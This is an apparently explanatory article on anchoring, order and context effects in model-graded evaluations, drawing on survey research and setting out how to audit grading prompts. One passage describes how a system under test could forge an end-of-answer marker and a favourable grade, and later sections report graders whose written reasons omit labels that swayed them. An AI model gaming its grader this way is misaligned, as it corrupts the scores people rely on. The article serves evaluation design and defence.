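# Anchoring and context effects in model-graded evaluations

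## What a grading model sees besides the answer

In a model-graded evaluation, a language model scores an AI system's answers, rather than a person or a fixed rule. Testers put questions to the system and send each answer to the grading model, or grader, with instructions for marking it. Research papers often call the grader a judge and the method "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Testers then combine the scores into a pass rate, an average or a ranking, and companies and governments use such figures to compare systems.

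Besides the answer, the grading model's prompt contains the question and the marking instructions. It may also contain a correct answer for comparison, a score from an earlier round, or answers from other systems. Any of these can change the mark even if the answer stays the same. Survey researchers have studied a similar problem in people for decades, since earlier questions can change how people answer later ones.

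### Why a model does the grading

A fixed rule is the simplest way to score an answer. *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's software library for building evaluations, includes several. One checks for the expected text anywhere in the output, and another checks for it at a known position, such as the end. Rules like these work well when the right answer is a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option.

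Text-matching checks work badly on ordinary prose. One question in the Inspect tutorial's small test of cybersecurity advice is "What attributes should I set on cookies for strong security?", and the expected answer is "secure samesite and httponly". Suppose a system replies, "Set HttpOnly, Secure and SameSite=Strict." The reply is right, but a search for the expected text fails because the words come in a different order. The tutorial uses a model to grade this test for reasons like this.

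Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares code, human and model graders. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it may mark a valid answer wrong if the answer takes an unexpected form. Human graders remain the standard for quality but are slow and expensive. Models can grade open-ended answers at scale, though they cost more than code, can give different marks on different runs, and need calibration against human graders.

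Official guidance is similar. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives scale and consistency as the reasons to automate. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. That check is necessary, but it measures only how well the whole prompt performs on average. It does not show which part of the prompt produced a given mark, and if the human graders saw the same old scores as the model, both may have been biased in the same direction.

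### Scoring one answer and comparing two

A grading model can score a single answer, say from 1 to 5, or read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Scoring works without a second answer, and evaluators can average the scores or compare them with a pass mark. Choosing between two answers avoids the need for a common scale, but the better answer may still be poor.

When a grader compares two answers, the rival answer is part of the task, so the verdict should depend on it but not on which answer comes first. When a grader scores a single answer, it has no rival to measure against, so its standard for a score of 4, for example, has to come from its training or from the rest of the prompt.

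According to Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, most research on grader bias has dealt with comparisons between answers. They turned to scoring after an unexpected result in their work grading a financial advice assistant. When they added one example answer at a particular score level to the prompt, the scores of other, unrelated answers shifted.

### The parts of a grading prompt

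Inspect's ready-made prompts are a good example because many evaluators will start from them. The table uses the cookie question to illustrate the parts a grading prompt can have.

| Part | In the cookie example | In Inspect's default prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The question about cookie attributes | Always |
| Reference answer | "secure samesite and httponly" | When the dataset supplies one |
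| Rubric | Correct if the reply contains what the reference contains, otherwise incorrect | Always, in some form |
| Answer | "Set HttpOnly, Secure and SameSite=Strict." | Always |
| Metadata | Where the question came from, the name of the system, an earlier score | Only if the evaluator writes a custom template |
| Other items | Earlier turns of the conversation, scored examples, other systems' answers | Earlier turns as an option, the rest only with custom work |

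The file *R/scorer-model.R* in vitals, a package for the statistical language R, reproduces two default templates from an earlier version of Inspect. The general-purpose template presents the task, then the system's answer, then a "criterion", followed by the question "Does the submission meet the criterion?" The grader must explain its reasoning first and end with a letter, C for correct or I for incorrect. The other template is for checking facts, and the tutorial uses Inspect's fact-checking scorer for the cookie question. This template presents the question, then an answer labelled "Expert", then the system's answer, and tells the grader to ignore differences in style, grammar and punctuation.

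The "criterion" slot in one template and the "expert" slot in the other use the same column of the dataset. The first template therefore presents the words "secure samesite and httponly" to the grader as a requirement, after the answer, while the second presents them as an expert's reply, before the answer. The dataset alone doesn't show which role the words will have, so an audit has to start from the finished prompt that the grader receives.

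The current version, documented in the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading*, wraps each part of the prompt in its own markers, which include a random eight-character code. Without the code, a system could write something into its answer that looks like the end of the answer followed by a favourable grade. The system cannot know the code in advance, so it cannot forge the marker. This protects against tampering from inside the answer, but not against legitimate material elsewhere in the prompt that happens to sway the grader.

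*Rubric* here means the written grading instructions, made up of criteria (what the grader should judge) and score levels (what each score means). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgment, an analytic one scores separate qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic one asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply mentions HttpOnly. Inspect's default, with its C or I, is short. The prompt in Li and colleagues is much fuller. It describes the job, shows a reference answer labeled "Score 5" (the top score), and explains all five score levels. The grader reads all of this before it sees the original question and the answer it has to grade.

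Metadata is the easiest part to overlook. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists timestamps, token counts (a measure of text length), model names and tasks as metadata. In Inspect, a custom template can refer by name to any metadata stored with a test question. The tutorial's example for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stores the worked solution as metadata for use in example prompts. A grading template that included that field would show the grader the full solution, which might be a good idea. It could just as easily include last month's score if that were stored as metadata.

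Inspect's built-in graders handle one answer per request, so the prompt includes other systems' answers only if someone adds them. One reason to add them is that grading twenty answers in one prompt costs less than sending the same instructions twenty times. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a set of grading tools that the company is phasing out, also recommends showing the grader scored examples of great, fair and poor answers.

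### Wanted and unwanted influence

A *context effect* is a change in a judgment caused by what surrounds the thing judged, while that thing stays the same. The term is common in survey research, and the textbook *Research Methods in Psychology* uses it for influences that come from a question's setting and not its content. A grading model would show a context effect if it gave the cookie answer a 4 by itself and a 3 when a longer answer appeared above it.

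An *order effect* is a context effect caused by the order in which material is presented. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide from the polling organisation Pew Research Center, describes how earlier questions can unintentionally provide context for later ones. A grader shows an order effect if it prefers whichever of two answers it reads first. *Anchoring* occurs when a judgment shifts towards a value shown beforehand, such as when a grader gives a 3 instead of a 4 because the prompt mentions an earlier score of 2.

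A *confound* is a difference between the things being compared, other than answer quality, that distorts the result. If the grader sees old scores attached to one system's answers but not to the other's, the old scores are a confound.

Some context effects are desirable. Suppose a system tells the user to set Secure and SameSite but omits HttpOnly. A grader might accept this reply without a reference answer but mark it incorrect with one. That is a context effect, because the mark changed while the answer stayed the same, but it is also the reason for supplying a reference. Now suppose the same reply scores lower only because the prompt shows that an earlier grader disliked it. The old score may carry some information about the answer, but this effect is unwanted because the evaluator wanted a second reading. A grade that is influenced by the first one repeats its mistakes, and the agreement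 between the two then looks like confirmation.

A rough way to tell whether information should affect a mark is to imagine an expert using it to defend the mark. The expert could justify a low mark by saying that the answer leaves out HttpOnly, but not by saying that it got a 2 last time.

The same piece of text can both help and mislead a grader. Another question in the cybersecurity test concerns storing passwords, and its reference answer recommends salted hashing "like Argon2 or bcrypt". That reference helps a grader catch a reply that suggests storing passwords unscrambled. It may also lead the grader to mark down a reply that names scrypt, a sound method that the reference doesn't mention. Li and colleagues define scoring bias as any measurable shift in scores when the scoring prompt changes, which includes both wanted and unwanted influence. In their experiments, a full-mark reference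 answer changed many scores and generally brought them closer to human ones. A shift in scores therefore shows that the grader used the material, but it takes further evidence to tell whether the material improved the grading.

### Three ways context can fall on the systems compared

Whether an unwanted effect matters depends a good deal on how the context is spread across the systems under test.

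Evaluators sometimes grade every system with the same rubric, reference answers and grader, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends, so that they compare the outputs and not differences in grading. If a harsh rubric lowers every system's marks by about the same amount, the ranking of average scores stays the same, but pass rates may change, and with them the judgment of whether a system is good enough. For example, a sample grader from OpenAI gives 1 for an exact match with the reference, 0.5 for a somewhat similar answer and 0 for anything else, with a pass mark of 0.5. Anything in the prompt that makes this grader a little stricter about what counts as "somewhat similar" turns bare passes into fails.

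Using the same reference text for every system can still affect their grades differently. If the reference answers are short and formal, a system that usually writes that way may look better next to them. How closely each system's answers resemble the reference is therefore a confound.

Context can also vary at random. If an evaluator shuffles the answers and grades them in batches, each answer is graded alongside a random set of others, which can make it look better or worse. Inspect's random marker codes are a milder case. They change the prompt slightly on every request, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that grading the same answers again may not reproduce the original marks exactly. Random variation favours no system in the long run, but it adds noise, so detecting a real difference between two systems takes more questions. Survey researchers deliberately accept this tradeoff. The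 Pew Research Center shuffles many lists of answer options, while noting that this spreads the order effect evenly and does not remove it.

The most obvious confound is context that differs systematically between the systems being compared. Adding more questions doesn't help, because the same bias affects every one. The difference can arise in ordinary work. For example, an evaluator might improve the rubric halfway through a project, so the older system is graded with the first version and the newer system with the second. Pollsters face the same problem, and Pew Research Center warns that a change in a question's context can cast doubt on an apparent trend in opinion.

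The choice of grader can produce the same fault. In Inspect, the model under evaluation grades its own answers unless the evaluator specifies a grader. This default is convenient for a first try, but an evaluator who runs the same script on two models and changes only the model name ends up comparing scores that each model gave itself.

An auditor of a grading pipeline first lists everything the grader sees, notes whether each piece is the same for every system, and predicts whether it will raise or lower the marks. The auditor then changes one piece at a time to measure how far the marks move and whether the shift is large enough to alter the evaluation's conclusions. After these tests, the auditor repairs the pieces that need it.

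## Predicting the direction of an effect from survey research

Before testing a piece of context, an auditor needs to predict whether it will raise or lower the marks. Survey research is a good source of such predictions. For some eighty years, researchers have reordered questions in questionnaires, measured how the answers changed, and tried to explain why an earlier question raises later answers in one survey and lowers them in another. But their subjects were people giving opinions about politics or their own lives, so the predictions may not hold for model graders.

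### Four steps in answering a question

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) gives the standard account, which divides answering into four steps. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, combines these into a judgment, and reports it by picking one of the options. Earlier questions can interfere at each step, shifting the answer towards the surrounding material (*assimilation*) or away from it (*contrast*).

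Context most easily changes how people interpret a question when the question is unclear. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. Of those who had just answered a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% of those who had answered neutral questions. The first group had apparently taken it for an anti-inflation measure. Scattering the inflation questions through the questionnaire removed the effect, and so did clearer wording in a repeat of the experiment with another unfamiliar issue. In grading, a vague criterion is like an unclear survey question. If a rubric asks for "good security advice" and the prompt also contains a scored example about encryption, the grader may apply the criterion as if it were about encryption.

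Survey respondents rarely retrieve everything they think about an issue. They sample what comes to mind most easily, and that depends on earlier questions. For example, support for legal abortion was higher after questions about women's rights than after questions about traditional values. This shift should occur mainly in people with mixed views, because committed partisans recall the same arguments either way. If graders behave similarly, context should matter most for borderline answers.

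Respondents who notice an irrelevant influence may also discount it. In an experiment by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, people's current mood affected how they rated their lives as a whole, but not when the interviewer had first asked about the weather, which gave them an obvious explanation for the mood.

Context can also supply the standard of comparison for a judgment. Fritz Strack and co-workers had people recall pleasant or unpleasant events and then rate their lives. Recalling pleasant events from the present raised the ratings, while recalling pleasant events from the past lowered them, apparently because the present looked dull by comparison. The exception was when people recalled the past so vividly that it lifted their mood. In general, Tourangeau and Rasinski expect judgments to shift away from an extreme standard (contrast) and toward a moderate one (assimilation). An excellent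 answer earlier in a grading prompt should therefore make an average one look worse.

Finally, the respondent has to fit the judgment to the answer options, and may adjust it to stay consistent with earlier answers or to appear moderate. In one experiment, an earlier ranking task moved later ratings towards an extreme anchor, but the effect disappeared when every point on the scale had a label. The task had apparently changed how people used the scale without changing their opinions. Similarly, a drop from 4 to 3 in a grader's marks may reflect a lower assessment of the answer or a stricter reading of what a 4 requires.

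This account is less helpful for predicting direction than it may appear. One piece of context can act at several steps at once, and Tourangeau and Rasinski warn that the effects are hard to predict and sometimes fail to replicate. Careful thought doesn't reliably prevent them, because it may bring to mind more considerations of the kind that the earlier questions favoured. Evaluators shouldn't assume that having a grader write out its reasoning before the mark prevents context effects.

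### One pair of questions, two opposite effects

In a US survey that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported in 1981, 52.4% of married respondents called themselves "very happy" with life in general when that question came first. When it followed a question about their marriage, 38.1% did, even though well over 60% described the marriage as very happy. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, found the opposite effect. Smith reports in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* that 56.1% of people with very happy marriages called themselves very happy in general when the marriage question came first, and 47.5% when it came second.

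Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, explain such reversals by the rules of conversation. Someone who is asked "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?" will probably talk about the children, having already covered the wife. If the first question is "How is your work?", the answer about the family is likely to include her. So respondents leave a specific matter out of their answer to a general question if they see the two questions as belonging together. If they see the questions as unrelated, the specific matter stays on their minds and influences the general answer.

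To test this, Strack and colleagues asked 180 students at the University of Illinois to rate their happiness with dating and with life in general. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.16 when the general question came first, and 0.55 when the dating question came first, at the bottom of the previous page. When the dating question came first but a joint introduction announced "two areas of life", the correlation was 0.26. The students might have ticked the same number twice, so a second experiment replaced the question about happiness with dating with one about how often they went on dates. The correlation was −0.12 with the general question first, 0.66 with the dating question first, and 0.15 with the joint introduction.

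In 1991, Schwarz, Strack and Hans-Peter Mai published a version about marriage and life satisfaction. The correlations under the same three arrangements were 0.32, 0.67 and 0.18.

In the student experiments, the joint introduction never lowered the correlation below its level in the general-first order. The students seem to have set their dating aside, a weaker effect than reacting against it. Average happiness hardly changed in any condition, so a comparison of averages would have missed that question order changed how closely students' answers followed their love lives. A grader's average mark could likewise stay the same while the ranking of individual answers changed.

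The same ambiguity arises when a grader scores accuracy and then overall quality. The overall mark may give accuracy extra weight, or it may cover everything except accuracy. Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest that after enough specific questions, people read a general question as a summary of them. A rubric with eight criteria might therefore affect the overall mark differently from a rubric with one.

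### The classic experiments and their replications

Most of the evidence on question order comes from split-ballot experiments, in which random parts of the sample get different versions of a questionnaire. In one from 1948, 37% of Americans were willing to let Communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among those who were first asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is that people who have just claimed a right for their own side feel it is only fair to grant it to the other.

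A 1947 poll found a similar pattern for election spending. Support for letting businesses spend money on campaigns was 13% when that question came first and 24% when it followed a question about labour unions. Support for union spending fell from 23% to 16% when the union question came second.

Schuman and Presser's abortion experiment found an effect in the opposite direction. In 1979, 61% of respondents supported legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children when asked that question first, but 48% did when they had first been asked about abortion in cases where the baby was likely to have a serious defect. Answers to the birth defect question were about the same in either order.

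Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated the spending and abortion experiments between 2013 and 2015 with 25,640 people from 12 countries, using probability samples, which represent a whole population. In the United States, support for business spending rose by about five points when that question came second, and support for union spending fell by nearly six. The abortion effect appeared in every country except Japan and exceeded 20 points in Germany.

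The effects have held up better than the explanations for them. If fairness explains the spending experiment, the order should matter only where people favour one group over the other. Four of the eleven samples showed no such preference and, as predicted, none of the four showed an order effect. The usual explanations for the abortion effect are that respondents subtract birth defects from the woman's possible reasons, or that her reason looks weak beside a stronger one. Both require people to consider a birth defect the better reason. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden they didn't, but the effect appeared anyway. Smith had already noticed something similar in the original data, where people who rejected abortion even for a birth defect shifted by about 13 points, as did those who accepted it.

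An effect can be well established in people even when the explanation given for it is wrong. This is a problem for using the theory to predict the direction of the effect in a language model, because the explanation would have to apply to the model too.

Order effects are also less common than the famous cases suggest. Smith examined 358 questions that appeared in different contexts in versions of the 1988 General Social Survey, and judged that answers had really shifted on only about six. Together with a similar check of a Detroit survey, this suggests a rate of one question in 40 to 60. He considers that an underestimate, because questions on the same topic had mostly stayed together in a fixed order.

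Context effects are common among closely related questions but don't extend far beyond them. In *Context Effects in Attitude Surveys*, Tourangeau, Singer and Presser (2003) ran five question-order experiments in each of two surveys about privacy. Four of the five changed the answers in both surveys, but none affected attitude questions later in the questionnaire. *Where to place sensitive questions*, a recent study of survey experiments, also found that placement made little difference to measures of prejudice. If graders behave similarly, an auditor should first check material that is near the answer and resembles it, such as another system's answer to the same question.

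The effect of an earlier question can depend as much on how people answered it as on the question itself. In eight of ten experiments that Smith examined, the shift depended at least partly on the previous answer. For example, people who favoured national service for women almost all favoured it for men too, in either order. Among those who opposed it for women, support for men's service was 39% when the question about men came first and 28% when it came second. In two other experiments, the shift changed direction at one end of the scale. A grader may likewise treat an answer differently after failing the previous one than after passing it, and the two shifts could cancel out in the average.

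Countries kept nearly the same ranking whichever order the questions were asked in. Across the samples in Stark and colleagues, national levels of support when a question came first correlated at 0.91 or higher with levels when it came second. But each comparison used the same order in every country, like an evaluation that grades every system with one fixed prompt. The result doesn't show that rankings would hold in an evaluation where the context differs between systems.

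### A number shown beforehand

In the survey experiments, the earlier material had some bearing on the later question, but anchoring can occur even with an irrelevant number. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, participants watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

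Many Labs, a 2014 replication project, used other anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people and found larger effects than the original study did. One question asked for the distance from San Francisco to New York, after telling participants either that it was more than 1,500 miles or that it was less than 6,000. Unlike the wheel, these anchors contained true information, so they are a poor test of whether a plainly random number has the same effect. They are more like an earlier score in a grading prompt, which usually gives some information about the answer.

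### Order effects in human labelling

Labeling data for AI training is much closer to grading than answering a survey is, since annotators apply written definitions to one text after another. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and co-workers in which annotators decided whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Annotators marked 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it came after the question about offensive language. Perhaps those who had already called a tweet offensive felt less need to call it hateful too, much as married people left out their marriage when rating their general happiness.

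Kern and colleagues then had 917 annotators label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language under five layouts. Reversing the two questions for each tweet made a much smaller difference this time, with 29.6% marked as hate speech when that question came first and 28.2% when it came second. The layout mattered more, with 26.8% marked as hate speech when both questions were on one screen and 33.5% when annotators checked all their tweets for hate speech before going back to check them for offensive language.

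Annotators also labeled fewer tweets as offensive when they looked for offensive language on the second pass (54.4%) than on the first (59.0%). Tiredness may have affected the later labels. If so, part of the human effect might not appear in a language model.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that annotators' judgments also changed with the order in which they saw the items. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, studied three sets of crowdsourced labels and reported that a poor item may raise or lower the score of the next one. So even annotation, the closest human parallel to model grading, doesn't establish which direction the effect will take.

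### Whether language models respond like people

The survey findings would be more useful if language models had the same response biases as people, but early results were discouraging. In 2023, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues gave nine models survey questions altered in ways known to shift human answers. The models' answers generally did not shift as people's do, and they also changed in response to alterations, such as typing errors, that had no significant effect on people's answers.

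Newer work is mixed. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a study by Rupprecht and colleagues that put World Values Survey questions to 18 models in 334,800 simulated interviews. Almost all the models favoured options that came late in the list. People tend to do the same when an interviewer reads the options aloud, but they more often favour early options when they read the list themselves. Sandhan and colleagues gave models personality tests and found that the influence of question order varied from model to model.

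Kang also tested a model against a regularity in human answers, the QQ (quantum question) equality. In a 1997 Gallup poll, half the respondents said whether Bill Clinton was honest and then whether Al Gore was, and the other half answered in the opposite order. Clinton's rating was 50% when his question came first and 57% when it came second. Gore's was 68% when his came first and 60% when it came second. Each rating moved towards the other man's. Yet the share of people who gave the two men different answers was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. Researchers have found a similar balance in 72 datasets. For any questions A and B, the equality holds when

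*q* = P(answers differ, A first) − P(answers differ, B first) = 0.

The equality follows from a theory of judgment that borrows its mathematics from quantum physics, but a much simpler habit produces it as well. Suppose that people repeat their first answer with probability *r* and otherwise answer the second question afresh. Let *a* and *b* be the shares who say yes to A and to B when each comes first. The two answers then differ with probability

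(1 − *r*) × [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)].

Swapping *a* and *b* leaves this unchanged, so *q* is zero. But putting A first still moves the yes share for B by *r*(*a* − *b*), towards the share for A. A model could therefore satisfy the equality just by repeating its first answer, so passing the test would not show that it forms judgments as people do.

Kang put 18 pairs of two-option questions to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, inserting each possible first answer into the conversation in turn and recording the probabilities the model gave to the second answer. The equality failed for 13 of the 18 pairs, but for four pairs the result depended on which option was labeled A. For 17 pairs, the model put more than 99% of the probability on one option in most of the measurements. When Kang instructed the model to answer as a survey respondent, it still put nearly all the probability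 on one option for 7 of the 8 pairs in that version.

The audit shows that question order and the letters labeling the options can strongly affect a model's answers. It can't show why, because several explanations are compatible with near-certain answers. It also covers only one small model, and it uses opinion questions instead of grading tasks.

A weak influence may affect a nearly certain model grader differently from a survey percentage. The percentage combines many people, some of whom are close to changing their minds, so it moves a little. Such a model gives the same answer almost every time, so a weak influence may leave most of its answers unchanged and completely reverse a few. An auditor who tests new context on five or ten answers could easily see no change.

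Survey theory suggests hypotheses about how context affects graders, but only measurement can establish the direction of an effect. For many pieces of context, the theory supports opposite predictions. The table applies the theory to an accurate but clumsily written answer of middling quality.

| Context in the prompt | Reason to expect a higher mark | Reason to expect a lower mark |
|---|---|---|
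| An excellent answer just before it | The good impression carries over | The answer looks worse by comparison |
| An earlier score of 2 out of 5 | The grader discounts the old score and overcorrects | The old score acts as an anchor |
| A high mark for accuracy, given before the overall mark | Accuracy dominates the overall mark | The overall mark covers only what is left, such as the clumsy style |

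The auditor should write down the expected direction before running the test. Either direction would have a plausible explanation, so an auditor who waits could too easily claim that the theory predicted the result.

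## Testing one piece of context at a time

To test a prediction about a piece of context, an auditor has the model grade the same answers with and without that context, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Some marks will differ even if the context has no effect, because trivial edits can also change marks and graders don't always give the same mark when a prompt is repeated. The auditor therefore needs a second comparison, in which nothing important changes, to measure how much marks normally vary.

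### Listing what the grader receives

A good way to start the list of context is to compare, line by line, the logged prompts for two systems on the same question. Any difference other than the answer is a possible confound, and the auditor should test those fields first.

For the cybersecurity test, part of the list might look like this, with a prediction and a test for each field:

| Field | Same for every system? | Prediction | Test |
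|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Yes | Lower marks for sound methods it doesn't mention | Swap in another correct answer |
| Earlier score | No, only the older system has one | Marks move towards the earlier score | Remove it |
| System name | No | Higher marks for a well-known name | Swap the names of two systems |
| Date of the answer | No | Higher marks for recent answers | Swap the dates |

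It also helps to decide in advance how large an effect has to be to count. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) set a threshold before measuring what happens when a grader marks many answers in one prompt. They required the share of changed verdicts to exceed the largest share produced by a trivial edit, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference at least 2 percentage points. Star ratings of reviews did not meet this threshold, so they limited their claim to more ambiguous judgments. Without such a rule, testing many fields will produce false alarms. If an auditor runs independent tests on ten harmless fields, there is about a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero.

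### Split ballots and repeated grading

Survey researchers use split-ballot experiments to test wording as well as question order. In January 2019, 60% of Americans who were asked about "jobs" said that plenty were available locally, compared with 48% of those who were asked about "good jobs", according to Pew Research Center's *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’*. Each respondent got one version at random, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects, and the wording explains the gap.

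The groups are never exactly alike, so small experiments are imprecise. Fowler (2004) compared question wordings with about 75 adults per version. At that size, two percentages near 50 have to differ by about 16 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Asking the same people both versions would remove the differences between groups. Researchers have often avoided this because people remember their first answer and may want to appear consistent. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared the two approaches in six studies and found that repeated questioning usually gave the same results with much better precision. Memory and the wish to appear consistent seem to matter less than researchers feared, but they can never be ruled out entirely with people.

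If each request to a grading model starts a new conversation, the model has no memory of its earlier marks, so the auditor can have it grade every answer under every version of the prompt. Each answer then serves as its own control, so differences in quality between answers don't affect the comparison.

This depends on each call being fresh. Some pipelines carry over conversation history, and some store replies and return the stored copy when a prompt repeats, which makes a grader look perfectly consistent. Providers may also update a hosted model without changing its name, so the auditor should alternate between prompt versions rather than run all of one on Monday and all of the other on Friday. Human graders included for comparison remember what they have already seen, so a split ballot is still safer for them.

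### Measuring the noise

A noise baseline is the flip rate (the share of verdicts that differ between two versions of the prompt) for changes that shouldn't matter. Xie and Alanwar used three such changes. They renamed the item labels ("c0" became "m0", and so on), reworded the instruction, and ran prompts one at a time instead of several in parallel, which slightly alters numerical rounding.

Xie and Alanwar's graders always chose the most likely output, so they used no deliberate randomness. Rounding alone still changed 0.5–2.1% of the five main models' verdicts when they judged harmful comments and graded short answers. The larger of the other two effects was between 4.2% and 8.4%, depending on the model and task. Xie and Alanwar subtracted the largest baseline from the flip rate they were studying and called the remainder the excess.

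The most obvious baseline is how much the marks vary when the identical prompt is repeated, but it is usually too low. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeated calls measure only the randomness in the model's output. An evaluation uses one phrasing of the instructions, and repeating it doesn't measure how much the marks depend on that phrasing.

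An experiment by survey methodologists shows how large the gap can be. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the 3,000 tweets from the earlier human experiment for offensive language and hate speech. They ran each combination three times, using 12 task designs that differed in whether the model gave both labels together, how many tweets it saw at once and whether it stated its confidence.

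Median agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.91 between repeated runs and 0.76 between task designs. Estimating the share of offensive tweets from a sample of 3,000 gives a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Run-to-run variation raised this only to 1.6 points, but adding the variation between task designs raised it to 11.1. A grader can therefore be very consistent across repeated runs and still depend heavily on its prompt.

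Noise also depends on which answers the grader marks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. But for each model the median was 6% or less, while eight pairs exceeded 20%. The auditor should therefore measure the baseline on the same answers as the main test, because a baseline from easy answers would make ordinary noise on closely matched answers look like a context effect.

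Yagubyan calls this figure a flip rate too, but it isn't comparable with a flip rate between two prompts. If there are two possible verdicts and 10% of a pair's verdicts differ from the majority, two calls chosen at random disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The experiment also shuffled which answer came first, so some of the apparent noise may be an order effect.

This kind of control can change what an experiment appears to show. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that when the wording of a survey question changed, some models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's. Typos also shifted those models' answers, so the wording result was weak evidence of a human-like bias.

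### Matched control prompts

Removing a field often changes more than one thing. The prompt becomes shorter, a heading disappears, and the answer may move closer to the instructions. A matched control keeps the layout and replaces only the content the auditor suspects.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier score affects a new one. One of their prompts presented the answer as a revision, and another added both an attempt number and an earlier score, so the difference between the two can't be attributed to the score alone. They say that separating the effects would take a matched template with an irrelevant number.

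An auditor could use four versions:

| Version | Line added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | "Queue number: 2" |
| C | "Prior score: 2" |
| D | "Prior score: 4" |

Comparing version A with B shows the effect of adding a line that contains a number. Comparing B with C shows the effect of presenting the same number as a score, and comparing C with D shows whether the score's value matters. If the marks already fall in version B, the grader may be anchoring on an irrelevant number, as people did with the wheel of fortune. The extra line itself could also be responsible, and a fifth version with a word in place of the number would help distinguish the two explanations.

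For labels such as a system's name, a swap is often the best control. The auditor puts label X on the first answer and label Y on the second, then swaps the labels. Both prompts contain the same words, so neither length nor layout can explain a change in the verdict.

### Why reading the explanation is not enough

Many graders write a reason for each verdict, and searching those reasons for mentions of a label would take less work than running an experiment. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. They gave six models 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, and asked which of each pair was better. They added invented labels to the pairs, such as dating one story to 2025 and the other to 1950, and then swapped the labels.

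The table shows the results for stories. The shift is how much the grader's rate of choosing the first story changed, in percentage points, when the labels were swapped. A positive shift means the grader favoured the newer date or the human author. The other columns give the share of explanations that mentioned the label.

| Grader | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Human or AI author: shift | Human or AI author: mentioned |
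|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices followed the date strongly, but its explanations never mentioned it. On factual answers, Gemma shifted by 37 points and Qwen by 32, and the date appeared in 46% of Gemma's explanations and 57% of Qwen's. GPT-4o shifted by 30 points on factual answers, but its explanations never mentioned the date.

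The mention of a label in an explanation isn't good evidence that the label influenced the verdict either. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Gemma mentioned them in 25% of its explanations of factual verdicts and Qwen in 46%, but Gemma's verdicts shifted by 0 points and Qwen's by −3. An auditor who relied on the explanations would have investigated the ethnicity label and missed most of the effect of dates.

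With 100 pairs, a shift of a few points in these figures could be chance. Marioriyad and colleagues define their measure as the share of verdicts that flipped, but their tables report the net difference, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the true flip rates may be higher than the shifts in the table but not lower. The prompt also asked for the choice before the reason, so the reason could not have guided the choice. Asking for reasoning first might give different results. All six models are now old. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025), a smaller study, found similar shifts in two models and no explanation that mentioned a label.

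Explanations are still useful for finding fields to test. Asking the grader how confident it is has a different drawback, because the request is itself a piece of context. In the tweet experiment, adding this request raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

### Four measures of a shift

Suppose the grader marks *n* answers without a field and again with it. Four measures are commonly used, and each can miss a real effect.

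| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of answers whose verdict changes | The direction of the changes, and any change that doesn't cross the pass mark |
| Net shift | Pass rate or average mark with the field, minus the same figure without it | Changes in opposite directions, which cancel out |
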